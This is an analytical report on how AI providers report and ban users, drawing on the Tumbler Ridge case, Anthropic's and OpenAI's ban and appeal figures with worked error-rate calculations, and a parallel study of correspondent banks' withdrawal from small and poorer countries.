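In the United States, a bank must file a suspicious activity report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that transactions of $5,000 or more involve criminal money or serve no apparent lawful purpose. It normally has 30 days from spotting the activity, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, and must also call the police immediately if the matter is urgent. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a US Treasury bureau with a database that investigators can search. The bank may not tell the customer,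 and the law protects it from being sued for reporting. Canadian banks send similar reports to Canada's agency, FINTRAC, when they have "reasonable grounds to suspect" a link to money laundering or terrorist financing, with no minimum amount.

The bank therefore reports on suspicion alone, long before it could show that a crime was imminent. Suppose a customer with a modest salary receives nine transfers of $9,000 from strangers in a month. The bank files a report without needing to know what the money is for. If a second bank later reports the same person, an investigator can connect the two reports. OpenAI's reviewers had no equivalent place to send a worrying but inconclusive case, so they could either call the police or keep the matter inside the company.

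Police sometimes want a suspicious bank account left open so they can watch it without alerting the suspect. Under FinCEN's 2007 guidance, the request should be in writing, come from a supervisor or a prosecutor's office, and state its purpose and duration, which should not exceed six months, although the agency can ask again. The bank can refuse. If it agrees, it must keep filing suspicious activity reports. Since the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, regulators cannot punish a bank merely for keeping an account open as requested. This protection covers only the period of the request, and the agency must involve FinCEN first.

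A keep-open request would have been impossible in the Tumbler Ridge case, because police can't ask a provider to watch an account they don't know about. Such a request would also be riskier for a chatbot than for a bank. The bank processes payments it would have processed anyway, and investigators can often trace the money afterwards. An AI provider would be letting its model continue a conversation about violence with someone the provider believed might commit it. If the model's replies encouraged that person, the police would have helped to keep the conversation going. The provider could reduce this risk by having staff read the chats as they came in, but someone would have to be ready to act on what they read.

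### The case against reporting more users

Wider reporting would expose many people who have done nothing wrong. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and some of them write crime novels, play violent games or describe intrusive thoughts that frighten them. If a looser standard flagged one user in 100,000 each year, a service with 500 million users would send the police 5,000 reports a year, and very few would concern a future killer. Officers would have to spend time on each report, which might delay their response to a real threat.

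Banking shows how a duty to report can produce this kind of excess. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year, partly because a bank risks a penalty for missing a case but usually risks nothing by filing an unnecessary report. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may give AI companies a similar incentive, since all of the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of telling the police too little. But while an unnecessary bank report usually sits unread in a database and the customer never learns of it, an unnecessary report of a violent threat may bring armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis. OpenAI cited the distress that police visits can cause as a reason not to over-enforce its policies, which is a reasonable concern even though it worked out badly for the company in this case.

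Privacy is at stake even when no officer visits. People tell chatbots about violent or suicidal thoughts they have told nobody else, partly because they expect no consequences. If they believed a reviewer might pass their words to the police, some would stop mentioning these thoughts, and others might switch to an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company can offer a helpline or notice that things are getting worse. Nobody has a good estimate of how many people would do this. With a looser threshold for reporting, companies could catch some dangerous users but lose sight of others, so the net effect on violence is uncertain.

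Van Rootselaar's case complicates this objection because she may have been both the person in distress and the threat. Judge Corley said a central issue in the lawsuits was how ChatGPT responded to someone who presented herself as a minor with mental health problems. The ban neither got her help nor alerted the police. Involving mental health experts, as OpenAI's revised process does, is therefore more promising than only lowering the threshold, provided the experts can recommend something other than a ban or a call to the police.

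A middle course would be to send uncertain cases to a specialist body that could compare reports from several companies and decide which ones merit a police visit, much as financial intelligence units do with reports from banks. That would spare the police some weak reports, but it would also create a file of people's most private conversations that the government could access, and most of those people would never know they were in it. Whether the benefit justifies this depends partly on how many referrals AI companies make now and how many turn out to be justified. O'Leary promised more transparency about OpenAI's reporting to the police, and the most useful first step would be to publish the company's figures for both.

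## Mistaken bans at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI rightly saw danger in Van Rootselaar's account but did too little about it. Providers also make the opposite mistake and close the accounts of people who have done nothing wrong. The best public evidence on how often this happens comes from Anthropic, which publishes twice a year how many accounts it has banned, how many appeals it has received and how many bans it has overturned.

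### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic (2025) reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, more than three times as many as in the previous eighteen months combined. The last three columns of the table come from dividing figures in the first three.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate | Overturned share of all bans |
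|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| Jan–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Jan–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, while overturned bans rose almost 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain why. It may have made more mistakes in 2026, or its reviewers may have got better at recognising them. It also doesn't publish its total number of accounts alongside these figures, so readers can't tell whether it banned a larger share of its users or had more users.

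Anthropic changed its description of the bans it counts. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy, the rules on harmful use. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) also named its consumer terms, commercial terms and policy on supported regions. If it started counting bans under these other terms and policies only when the description changed, the later totals are not comparable with the earlier ones. It may equally have counted them from the start and only changed the wording.

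### Why neither percentage measures wrongful bans

The true share of wrongful bans at Anthropic is probably higher than the 0.37 per cent overturned on appeal. The two would be equal only if every wrongly banned user appealed and won, and if Anthropic never restored a real misuser. There were only 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, and someone who loses a free account may find it easier to open another, or to switch to a different chatbot, than to argue with a company that has not told them what they did.

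The overturn rate of 10.6 per cent covers only people who appealed, so it may not hold for all bans. A paying customer with two years of saved work has a strong reason to appeal, while someone running 500 fake accounts who loses one still has 499 others and little to gain from drawing attention to any of them. If the rate did hold for all bans, Anthropic would have wrongly banned 1.2 million accounts in six months, almost thirty times the number it restored.

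Fake accounts could make the share of bans overturned look much lower than it is for real people. Suppose software had opened 10 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts in bulk. The 42,000 overturned bans would then be 3 per cent of the 1.4 million bans on real people. Anthropic doesn't divide its totals into fake and real accounts, or by the reason for the ban, so a reader can't tell whether this guess is close.

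The reasons for bans matter too. Even a perfect appeals process would uphold a ban on a harmless student in an unsupported country, because she broke Anthropic's rules.

The quality of Anthropic's reviews is hard to judge because it publishes nothing with these figures about how long a reviewer spends on an appeal, what evidence the reviewer sees or how many appeals were still waiting at the end of June. Outside reviewers can also have trouble judging a suspension. The Appeals Centre, which settles disputes between social media platforms and their European users out of court, describes this problem in its *Transparency Report* (2026). In the vast majority of its cases about suspended accounts, the platform was unable or unwilling to hand over the content it had acted on, so the centre could not judge independently whether the suspension was right.

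A little algebra shows how much depends on the missing numbers. Let $V$ be the number of overturned bans, $a$ the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and $r$ the share of those appeals that succeed. If reviewers never restore a misuser, the number of wrongful bans is

$$W = \frac{V}{a\,r}$$

With $V$ at 42,000, suppose half of the wrongly banned users appeal and 80 per cent of them succeed. Anthropic would then have made 105,000 wrongful bans, or 0.9 per cent of the total. If only a tenth appeal and half of those succeed, the number would be 840,000, or 7.4 per cent.

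### A worked example with a known error rate

An invented service makes the point clearer, because its true error rate is known from the start. It has 100 million accounts, of which 0.1 per cent, or 100,000, misuse it. A detector catches 90 per cent of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of everyone else. That means 90,000 misusers and 499,500 lawful users, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged accounts are guilty:

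$$\frac{90{,}000}{90{,}000 + 499{,}500} \approx 0.15$$

Staff then review every flagged account. They confirm 95 per cent of the misusers and clear 95 per cent of the lawful users, which leaves 85,500 misusers and 24,975 lawful users banned. Precision rises to about 77 per cent, so almost one banned account in four still belongs to a lawful user. However, a lawful user's chance of losing an account is only about one in 4,000. A provider could truthfully publish either figure, and readers would form very different impressions depending on which one they saw.

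Reviewing 589,500 accounts at five minutes each would take about 49,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 27 people. A large company can afford that, but five minutes may not be enough to understand an account with two years of conversations.

The result depends heavily on how independent the second review is. If reviewers see only the messages that set off the detector, they may well misread them as the detector did. If they cleared only half of the lawful users who were flagged, almost 250,000 lawful users would lose their accounts and precision would be about 26 per cent.

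Adding classifiers increases the share of lawful users wrongly flagged before review. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes running several at once, each for a particular kind of harm. If ten classifiers each wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of lawful users, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would flag about 4.9 per cent in total. Fewer than 2 per cent of all users flagged before review would be actual misusers. Real classifiers probably overlap in their mistakes, so the true effect would be smaller.

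Suppose the invented service publishes the same three figures as Anthropic. A tenth of its wrongly banned users appeal and a fifth of those succeed, while 2 per cent of the misusers appeal and none succeed. A second invented service bans the same number of accounts but takes far more care, so only 1 per cent of its bans are wrongful. Half of its wrongly banned users appeal and three quarters of those succeed, while 3 per cent of the misusers appeal and none succeed.

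| | Anthropic, Jan–June 2026 | Careless invented service | Careful invented service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful share of bans | unknown | 22.6% | 1% |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Overturn rate | 10.6% | 11.9% | 10.8% |
| Overturned share of all bans | 0.37% | 0.45% | 0.38% |

The two services would publish nearly the same statistics, both resembling Anthropic's, even though one makes more than twenty times as many wrongful bans as the other. An audit would reveal the difference, which better data on appeals would not. The provider could draw 1,000 bans at random, including ones nobody appealed, and have fresh reviewers with full access to the accounts judge each one. That sample is easily large enough to tell whether 1 per cent or 23 per cent of bans are wrongful.

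### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI publishes less information about this than Anthropic does. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports and 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, but gives no total for bans, appeals or reversals.

OpenAI files yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law that requires online services to disclose how they moderate content. These reports cover only users in the EU. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that warnings are recorded as suspensions and that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions. The suspension figures therefore overstate the number of bans.

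The template for these reports asks about accuracy and possible error rates. For 2024, OpenAI said that trained staff typically review the individual violations that can lead to a ban, and that internal experts check their work. It gave no error rate for bans. Its figures, such as a 42 per cent improvement on an internal test, were for a model that screens text and images for harmful content.

Google has published a figure on mistaken suspensions, though for advertisers and not for users of its AI models. Google's *Ads Safety Report* credits the company's Gemini model with cutting incorrect suspensions by 80 per cent in 2025, but doesn't say how many there were before. PPC Land's *Google's 2025 Ads Safety Report* adds that total suspensions fell from 39.2 million to 24.9 million, and that Google put this down mostly to better precision. If fewer mistakes explained the whole drop, Google would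 have wrongly suspended about 18 million advertisers in 2024, nearly half the total. That seems too many, so something else probably contributed.

Google's record on its AI products consists of scattered statements. In February 2026 it restricted users of Antigravity, its AI coding platform, who had connected it to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Google said this use had overloaded the system for other customers. VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage, cutting off OpenClaw users* reports that some users claimed to have lost their entire Google accounts. In *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, a post on Google's forum, vrbarros asked for help with a suspension and was told that a "system-wide automated unban" was under way. The reply did not give the number of accounts being restored. A mass reversal suggests that Google thought it had gone too far,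 though it may instead have forgiven people who did break a rule.

Social media platforms receive far more appeals. The European Commission reports that they reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed internally. Anthropic's reversal rate is about a third of that, which might mean it makes fewer mistakes or is less willing to admit them. The comparison is loose because the European figure includes deleted and hidden posts as well as closed accounts.

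### OpenAI's wrongful suspensions in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 OpenAI suspended an unknown number of accounts by mistake. Its status page attributed this to "an issue" without describing it further. According to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), which records the times of the updates, OpenAI began investigating at 1.26 in the afternoon and told users almost two hours later that it had suspended some of them incorrectly. It declared the problem solved at 4.09, but found more affected users that evening and closed the incident at 6.16 the next morning.

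The episode lasted about 17 hours, according to IsDown's page of the same title (2026), and affected ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the login service. Most users may have got back in much sooner. The suspensions also disrupted subscriptions and prepaid credits, which restoring access did not fully fix. OpenAI handled these problems separately and emailed the people affected. It has not published a count of them or an estimate of what they lost.

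OpenAI found and reversed these suspensions itself, so users did not have to win an appeal to get their accounts back. A provider that counted only successful appeals would leave such mistakes out of its statistics.

Appealing early may have been a disadvantage. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Madbaron (2026) complained that users who had waited got their accounts back, while those who had appealed at once and lost remained banned. OpenAI's staff replied that Madbaron's account was not part of the mass suspension. They said that the company had banned it a day earlier and that a specialist team had reviewed the case by hand, so the ban may have been correct. But they also said that support staff could not reopen a final appeal decision. When many accounts are banned by mistake, that rule could keep the first people to appeal locked out, because a reviewer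 may reject their appeals before anyone knows that the underlying data are wrong.

Even a successful complaint may not restore an account. In a forum post titled *Help! Banned (API + everything)*, a doctoral student who researches the security of language models describes setting off an automated flag for "cyber abuse". According to the student, a specialist at OpenAI later confirmed that the warning was a mistake, but the account, with its prepaid API credits, stayed locked. OpenAI's support staff agreed to investigate. The post gives only one side of a dispute, and like the other forum posts it can illustrate how a process might fail but not how often this happens.

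Later incidents are harder to interpret. On 25 June OpenAI acknowledged that a small number of users had wrongly lost their subscriptions, a fault that took about ten hours to fix, according to its notice *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026). *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25* (2026), a forum post, suggests that the same fault may have closed accounts, but OpenAI's notice mentions only subscriptions.

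Another wave of complaints began on 7 November. VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026) collected several of them. One came from a subscriber paying $200 a month who was enrolled in OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity specialists and logged in with a physical security key. Another user said that OpenAI had linked their account to a previously banned one, but that they had no other accounts. A third reported that OpenAI had rejected a detailed appeal in about a minute. By 8 November OpenAI had not said how many accounts it had closed or why, so it is unclear how many of these bans, if any, were mistakes.

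If the report of a one-minute rejection is accurate, a person is unlikely to have read the appeal. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI said that a human agent reviews appeals against closed accounts. The current wording, in OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), is weaker. The company says it "may reassess" a decision but does not mention who or what would do so.

### Belo and bans on whole organisations

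Belo, a financial technology firm in Argentina, lost all of its Claude accounts at once in April 2026. Patricio Molina, a Belo executive, wrote on X on 17 April that Anthropic had taken down more than 60 accounts without explanation. Staff lost access to their conversation histories, Claude's connections to their other software, and the "skills" they had set up for particular tasks. Anthropic restored the accounts after about 15 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). Neither company has estimated the cost of the interruption.

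The cause of the ban is only partly known. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes the notice Belo received. Anthropic wrote that its automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals associated with your account" that violated its Usage Policy, and that its team had then reviewed them. It did not name the rule Belo had supposedly broken. After the accounts were restored, Molina wrote that the ban had apparently been a false positive.

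The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the error to automated safeguards. But if the notice was accurate, people at Anthropic had also reviewed the evidence and upheld the mistaken finding. This is the weak kind of second review from the worked example, in which staff look at what the detector found and reach the same conclusion.

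Anthropic offered only an online form for appeals. Molina also complained on X, where his post spread widely, and he gave the platform some of the credit for getting the accounts back. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the form or the publicity worked, which matters to firms with fewer followers. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, by alpinisme on the forum Hacker News, described a similar ban on about 70 people at an agricultural technology company. Each employee received an email that seemed to concern only them, and the writer first checked their own recent activity for a possible cause. The employees realised that Anthropic had banned the whole firm only when they compared notes. At least a day after submitting the form, they were still waiting for an answer.

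Banning an organisation multiplies any mistake by the number of its members. Take the detector from the worked example, which wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of lawful users. The chance that it flags at least one person in a firm of 60 is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{60} \approx 0.26$$

After the second review, this falls to about 1.5 per cent. If the provider banned the whole firm whenever a wrongful flag survived the review, it would on average exclude almost sixty times as many innocent people as if it banned only the person flagged. Sixty colleagues who lost access at once also couldn't cover for one another, as they could if only one were locked out.

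Banning a whole organisation makes sense when the organisation itself is a fraud, like the fake law firm that OpenAI found in Cambodia. Closing one worker's account there achieves little because the manager will open another. The case for a company-wide ban is much weaker when one employee of an ordinary company asks for something forbidden. Belo's employees had separate accounts, so if the signals came from one or two of them, Anthropic could have suspended those first and asked the firm about the rest.

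A business that sells a product built on the API is more exposed, because it cannot choose its users as carefully as its employees. In the homework app with 40,000 pupils, the same detector would wrongly flag about 200 of them. If pupils misuse the service at the same rate as everyone else in the example, another 40 would be real misusers. No provider could keep such a customer if it acted on every flag, which is presumably why Anthropic uses thresholds for API accounts. But a threshold is hard to set well, because a large customer will reach any fixed number of violations through size alone, while a limit based on the share of requests lets a dangerous user hide among thousands of harmless ones.

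Providers can avoid cutting off a whole customer by telling its end users apart. OpenAI's API has a field for a safety identifier, and Anthropic's has one for a user ID. In either field, the customer can enter a code for each end user, such as a scrambled username, so that the provider can link suspicious requests from the same person without learning their name. The provider could then refuse that user's requests, or tell the customer whom to remove, without cutting off the other 39,999 pupils.

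This works only if the customer assigns the codes honestly and keeps banned pupils from signing up again. A reseller that wanted to hide a misuser could give that person a new code every hour. For an honest business, the codes mainly make a narrower response possible. They don't guarantee one, because Anthropic can still suspend the whole customer over a single user's violation under its commercial terms.

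## Correspondent banks' withdrawal from smaller and poorer countries

When Anthropic suspended Belo, it closed more than 60 accounts at once. A large international bank can cut off far more people by closing one account, if that account belongs to another bank. A correspondent bank makes payments abroad for another bank, called the respondent. Between 2011 and 2022 the number of these relationships fell by about 30 per cent worldwide, and some small island states lost more than half of theirs.

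### How a payment leaves a small country

Suppose a hotel owner in Samoa buys a $5,000 oven from a supplier in Ohio. Her bank has no branch in the United States, but it keeps a dollar account with a large bank in New York.

1. The hotel owner asks her bank to pay, and it takes the equivalent in Samoan tala from her account.
2. Her bank sends an instruction to the New York bank through SWIFT, the messaging network that carries most cross-border payment orders.
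3. The New York bank checks the payment for signs of money laundering or a breach of sanctions. It then deducts $5,000 from the Apia bank's account and pays the supplier's bank.
4. The supplier's bank adds the money to the supplier's account.

Money from tourists, aid agencies and relatives abroad takes the same route in reverse.

If the New York bank closes the account, the Apia bank loses the place where it keeps its dollars. It can look for another correspondent or pay through a bank in a third country, such as Australia, that still has an account in New York. If it can do neither, none of its customers can use it to pay or receive dollars, even those with clean records.

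For *Withdrawal from Correspondent Banking* (2015), the World Bank surveyed 110 banking authorities, 20 large international banks and 170 smaller ones. Most banks that had lost correspondents had found replacements, but sometimes only after a long and expensive search, and some reported much higher prices. Correspondents sometimes ended a relationship without explaining why, so the other bank could not tell what it needed to fix. The World Bank urged correspondents to give reasons and at least three months' notice.

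### The decline since 2011

The most complete figures come from SWIFT's records. If banks in Samoa exchange payment messages with three banks in the United States, Samoa has three "active correspondents" there. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20, found that the worldwide number of active correspondents fell by 15.5 per cent from 2011 to the end of 2017, and by 23 per cent for payments in dollars, according to ABA Banking Journal (2018). *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2023), an article published by Australia's central bank, reports that the worldwide number had fallen by about 30 per cent by 2022. Over the same period the number of payments grew by 61 per cent and their value by 37 per cent, so weak demand does not explain the decline.

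The CPMI (2023), a committee of central banks hosted by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), broke the losses down by region. The last column shows how many foreign countries the average country in each region could still pay directly.

| Region | Active correspondents, 2011–22 | Dollar correspondents, 2011–22 | Direct partner countries, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | −47.1% | −49.9% | 12.7 |
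| Oceania | −37.8% | −55.1% | 21.2 |
| Africa | −34.2% | −40.9% | 24.1 |
| Europe, excluding Eastern Europe | −34.2% | −41.4% | 83.4 |
| Eastern Europe | −34.0% | −45.6% | 63.3 |
| Asia | −29.9% | −39.1% | 42.9 |
| Northern America | −19.4% | −19.1% | 81.8 |

Melanesia, which includes Fiji, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Vanuatu, had the worst losses, with 63 per cent of its correspondents gone and 76 per cent of those for dollar payments. The Caribbean and South America each lost about half. Poverty alone does not predict the losses well, because western and central Africa lost less than northern Europe did. Rich countries could absorb the losses better because they had more links to begin with.

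Survey results are somewhat different. In one survey by IFC (2017), the World Bank's private-sector arm, 35 per cent of banks in sub-Saharan Africa reported a decline in correspondent relationships, compared with 27 per cent worldwide. Such surveys count the banks that have lost correspondents, while SWIFT's records count the relationships, so a region can look bad on one measure and fairly good on the other.

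The country figures need more caution. Fiji lost 66 per cent of its correspondents in one CPMI table and 34 per cent in another, with no explanation of the difference. Even the larger figure does not necessarily mean hardship. According to the Australian article, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) saw no significant pressure on Fiji's links, partly because most banks there are large foreign ones. Small domestic banks are more exposed, and two in Tonga had recently lost their dollar accounts.

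CPMI ended its yearly worldwide series with the 2022 data. The World Bank's *Safeguarding Financial Lifelines in the Pacific* (2025) puts the Pacific's loss since 2011 at 60 per cent, about the same as the 2022 figure. In May 2026 Emma Veve, an Asian Development Bank official, still described the withdrawal as a growing problem for small islands (Komai, 2026).

### Why a bank closes an account it believes is clean

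An illustrative calculation shows the incentive. A small foreign bank's account earns its correspondent $20,000 a year and costs $15,000 to monitor, which leaves a profit of $5,000. The correspondent thinks there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the account will lead to a $50 million fine. That adds an expected cost of $50,000 a year:

$$20{,}000 - 15{,}000 - (0.001 \times 50{,}000{,}000) = -45{,}000$$

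The correspondent bank closes the account even though it is 99.9 per cent sure that nothing will go wrong. To break even, it would have to charge $65,000, more than three times what it now earns from the account. With 1,000 such accounts, it would close them all to avoid one expected fine.

The result depends heavily on the assumed chance of a fine. At one in 10,000 the correspondent breaks even, and at one in 100,000 it makes $4,500 and keeps the account. Large fines are rare, so a bank has little evidence for choosing between these estimates. One very large penalty, such as the record $1.9 billion HSBC paid in 2012 for money-laundering failures (Nance, Tsingou and Kay 2021, *Heat versus Light*), can make the higher estimate seem sensible. Unclear rules also encourage caution. Large banks told the World Bank in 2015 that they didn't believe the law explicitly required them to check their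 respondents' own customers, but sometimes did so to be safe.

The correspondent's calculation leaves out the harm to other people. The correspondent gives up $5,000 in profit, while the hotel owner in Samoa and everyone else who banks with the respondent may lose much more.

An AI provider could face the same incentive with even less revenue at stake. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year. If the provider feared a $50 million court judgment, it would be better off closing the account once the chance of that judgment in a given year exceeded about one in 208,000, even if monitoring cost nothing. Providers have less evidence for this fear than banks have for their fear of fines, because the courts have not yet decided claims such as those over Tumbler Ridge.

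### Profit, mergers, sanctions and weak supervision

Banks most often give commercial reasons for leaving. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) cites a 2017 survey in which about 40 per cent of banks said they had ended relationships because of a change in business strategy. About a third mentioned relationships that no longer covered their costs, and 22 per cent mentioned compliance or reputation. These answers overlap, since the cost of compliance checks can make a relationship unprofitable. The correspondent in the illustrative calculation could truthfully say that it closed the account because the account was unprofitable, although it would have kept the account if there had been no risk of a fine.

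Rice and colleagues tested the competing explanations by comparing the share of correspondent banks each country lost between 2012 and 2018 with its economic growth, trade, corruption and other characteristics.

Mergers explained little of the decline. A merger between two correspondents can lower the count without any respondent losing access, but most mergers between major banks had happened before 2012. Domestic banking became more concentrated in 70 of the countries. This alone accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in losses, and the effect disappeared once the researchers allowed for other factors. They also found little sign that banks were replacing correspondents with their own foreign branches.

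US sanctions did not have the expected effect either. Congo and South Sudan gained correspondents in years when they were under sanctions. Syria and Yemen lost them, but the FATF had also listed both as high-risk for money laundering, so sanctions alone may not explain their losses.

Weak controls on money laundering were a much better predictor. Countries that the FATF repeatedly listed as high-risk lost about 20 to 25 percentage points more of their correspondents, while briefly being on its list of monitored countries made little difference. More corrupt countries also lost more, and countries with growing economies and trade lost less. Correspondents were therefore responding to risk, at least at the country level. A careful bank in a badly supervised country may still lose its correspondent because of the country's reputation.

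Rice and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and a comparison like this cannot prove what caused the losses. The analysis also explains the differences between countries better than it explains the overall decline. Western Europe lost 31 per cent of its correspondents between 2011 and 2022, and weak supervision is unlikely to be the reason there.

Nance and colleagues are more sceptical about the role of money-laundering rules. They accept that banks have cut ties with some regions and industries, but they doubt that enforcement caused this or that the cuts led to widespread, severe financial strain. They suggest that competition from financial technology firms and changes to other regulations, especially on how much capital banks must hold, also contributed. They found 2,170 news items that mentioned both de-risking and laundering, and 96 per cent of these appeared after the start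 of 2014, the year *The Economist* blamed American prosecutions for the trend. This shows when the explanation became popular but not whether it is right. Their warning against a single cause fits the survey answers well, but the heavy losses in countries on the FATF's list make it hard to believe that money-laundering rules played only a small part.

### What happened to exporters

Falling trade may cause correspondent banks to leave a country, or it may result from their departure. Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Relationships*, studied this problem in emerging Europe. They combined proprietary data on severed relationships with individual firms' export records to track exports by a local bank's business customers after the bank lost access to correspondents.

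The team's earlier brief, *How the Withdrawal of Global Correspondent Banks Hurts Emerging Europe* (2021), used an unexpected change by a US regulator. Local exporters did not cause the change, so if it drove correspondent banks away and the exports of affected firms then fell, the withdrawal is a more likely explanation than a decline in trade that was already under way.

Firms exported less after their banks lost correspondents, and some stopped exporting altogether. They made up only part of the loss by selling more at home, so their revenue fell and they employed fewer people. The forthcoming journal version of *Broken Relationships* adds that small and medium-sized firms suffered most and that some firms closed. The losses were big enough to reduce exports of particular products from the most exposed countries.

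Borchert and colleagues also found in 2021 that the damage was greater for trade with more distant countries. The 93 local banks they surveyed reported growing difficulty making foreign payments and severe problems reaching the American financial system. Some had turned to Russian and Austrian banks, but these were imperfect replacements.

This is the best evidence that closing correspondent accounts harms people the correspondent bank never assessed. A worker at a furniture factory could lose her job because a bank in New York stopped serving her employer's bank. Results for exporters in emerging Europe may be a poor guide to losses in Pacific islands, which depend more on tourism, aid and money from relatives abroad.

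A World Bank study of eight emerging economies, which Rice and colleagues cite, found only a limited effect on national economies. The two findings are compatible because a country's total trade and payments can stay steady while some of its small exporters go out of business.

### Longer chains, cash and other channels

Most payments still get through after a correspondent leaves, but they may take a longer route. Rice and colleagues used data on banks' deposits with one another to examine almost 46,000 possible pairs of sending and receiving countries in 2018. At least 14 per cent of the pairs had a direct link. Payments could go through one other country in another 74 per cent, and needed to go through two in 6 per cent. Eight destinations could not receive payments in any of these ways, and four Pacific islands could not send them either.

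A longer chain means more checks on the same payment. Smets (2025) explains in *Cross-border payments*, a speech for the BIS, that each bank in the chain separately checks the payment for money laundering and sanctions. If a problem appears late, the banks have to undo the earlier steps. These delays and duplicated checks add to already high costs. In early 2025, sending $200 abroad cost 6.5 per cent on average, or $13, while fees for fast domestic payments were typically well under 1 per cent.

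The cost of sending money home fell in most countries between 2012 and 2018, but it tended to fall less where more correspondent banks had withdrawn. Every country where it rose had lost correspondents. This is consistent with weaker competition keeping prices up, though the countries that lost the most correspondents may also have been expensive to serve for other reasons.

A bank that has lost its correspondent may send payments through the account of another local bank that still has one. Bankers call this a nested account. The correspondent then deals only with the bank in the middle and may know little about the bank behind it. Some authorities said in a 2015 World Bank survey that this worried them, but the survey could not establish how common nested accounts were.

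Other payments may leave the banking system entirely. People can use hawala, an informal network in which a sender gives cash to a dealer in one country and the dealer's contact pays out the same amount in another. They can also use cryptocurrencies or carry banknotes. The Australian article mentions anecdotal reports of money transfer firms taking cash to the Pacific, and cites a 2022 news story headlined "What Happened When $2.7m Arrived in a Backpack". (Closures of the accounts of firms like these, and of charities, have a history of their own.)

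Nobody knows how large this shift is. Rice and colleagues note that most countries received more money from migrants in 2018 than in 2012 despite losing correspondent banks, and suggest that some of this money could have come through less regulated channels. But the increase could equally reflect more migrants, higher wages or payments through the remaining correspondents.

Banks from other countries may also take over. The NZ Herald reports that Bank of China has opened an office in Papua New Guinea as Australian banks have sold or tried to sell their Pacific businesses. This could be a good replacement for customers, but it could also reduce Western governments' influence over the region's payments. That would be awkward if the banks left partly because of Western rules.

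Eight Pacific countries, including Fiji, Samoa and Tonga, have joined a World Bank project that offers temporary correspondent services if a country loses access, according to the World Bank's *Solomon Islands Joins Regional Initiative to Safeguard Financial Lifelines* (2025).

### No measure of the effect on crime

The research on exporters measured a cost of closing accounts, but neither it nor the BIS study measured whether money laundering fell. It may have fallen, because criminals who lose an easy route through a badly supervised bank have to find another, which may be slower, more expensive or more likely to attract attention. But they may switch to cash or another channel that the authorities watch less closely, as the FATF warned in 2014. The World Bank shared that concern in 2015 but said that the extent of the shift was unclear and outside the scope of its survey.

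Crime is also much harder to measure than exports, because launderers hide what they do. When payments move out of banks, the banks report fewer suspicious transactions even if crime hasn't fallen. Researchers could compare criminal cases involving countries that lost many correspondents with cases involving similar countries that lost few. But they would count only the crimes that investigators discover, and investigators may discover fewer once the money moves through channels that keep no records.

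### The US Treasury's 2023 strategy

In April 2023 the US Treasury published its first strategy on de-risking, which Congress had required in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. Officials consulted more than three dozen organisations, including banks, charities and regulators. Rosenberg (2023), in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking*, said they found that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions. She said compliance costs affect profitability, and listed reputation, sanctions and unclear expectations from regulators as other factors.

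The strategy focuses on smaller money service businesses, charities working in high-risk countries, and foreign banks that make few payments through their correspondents. Its recommendations include training bank examiners to apply consistent standards and consider the effects of de-risking. Treasury also wanted to explore digital identity systems that could make customer checks easier, and to help other countries strengthen their controls. It acknowledged that none of these measures was likely to transform the situation on its own.

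In *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* (2023), the law firm Davis Polk argues that Treasury played down the government's own role. It says compliance costs and the risk of penalties make many of these accounts unprofitable. It also says that banks are officially supposed to concentrate on the largest risks but believe their examiners want strict compliance with every technical requirement. Davis Polk wrote the analysis for financial institutions, and its clients would benefit from lighter rules, but the argument fits the evidence that laundering risk affected which countries lost correspondent banks.

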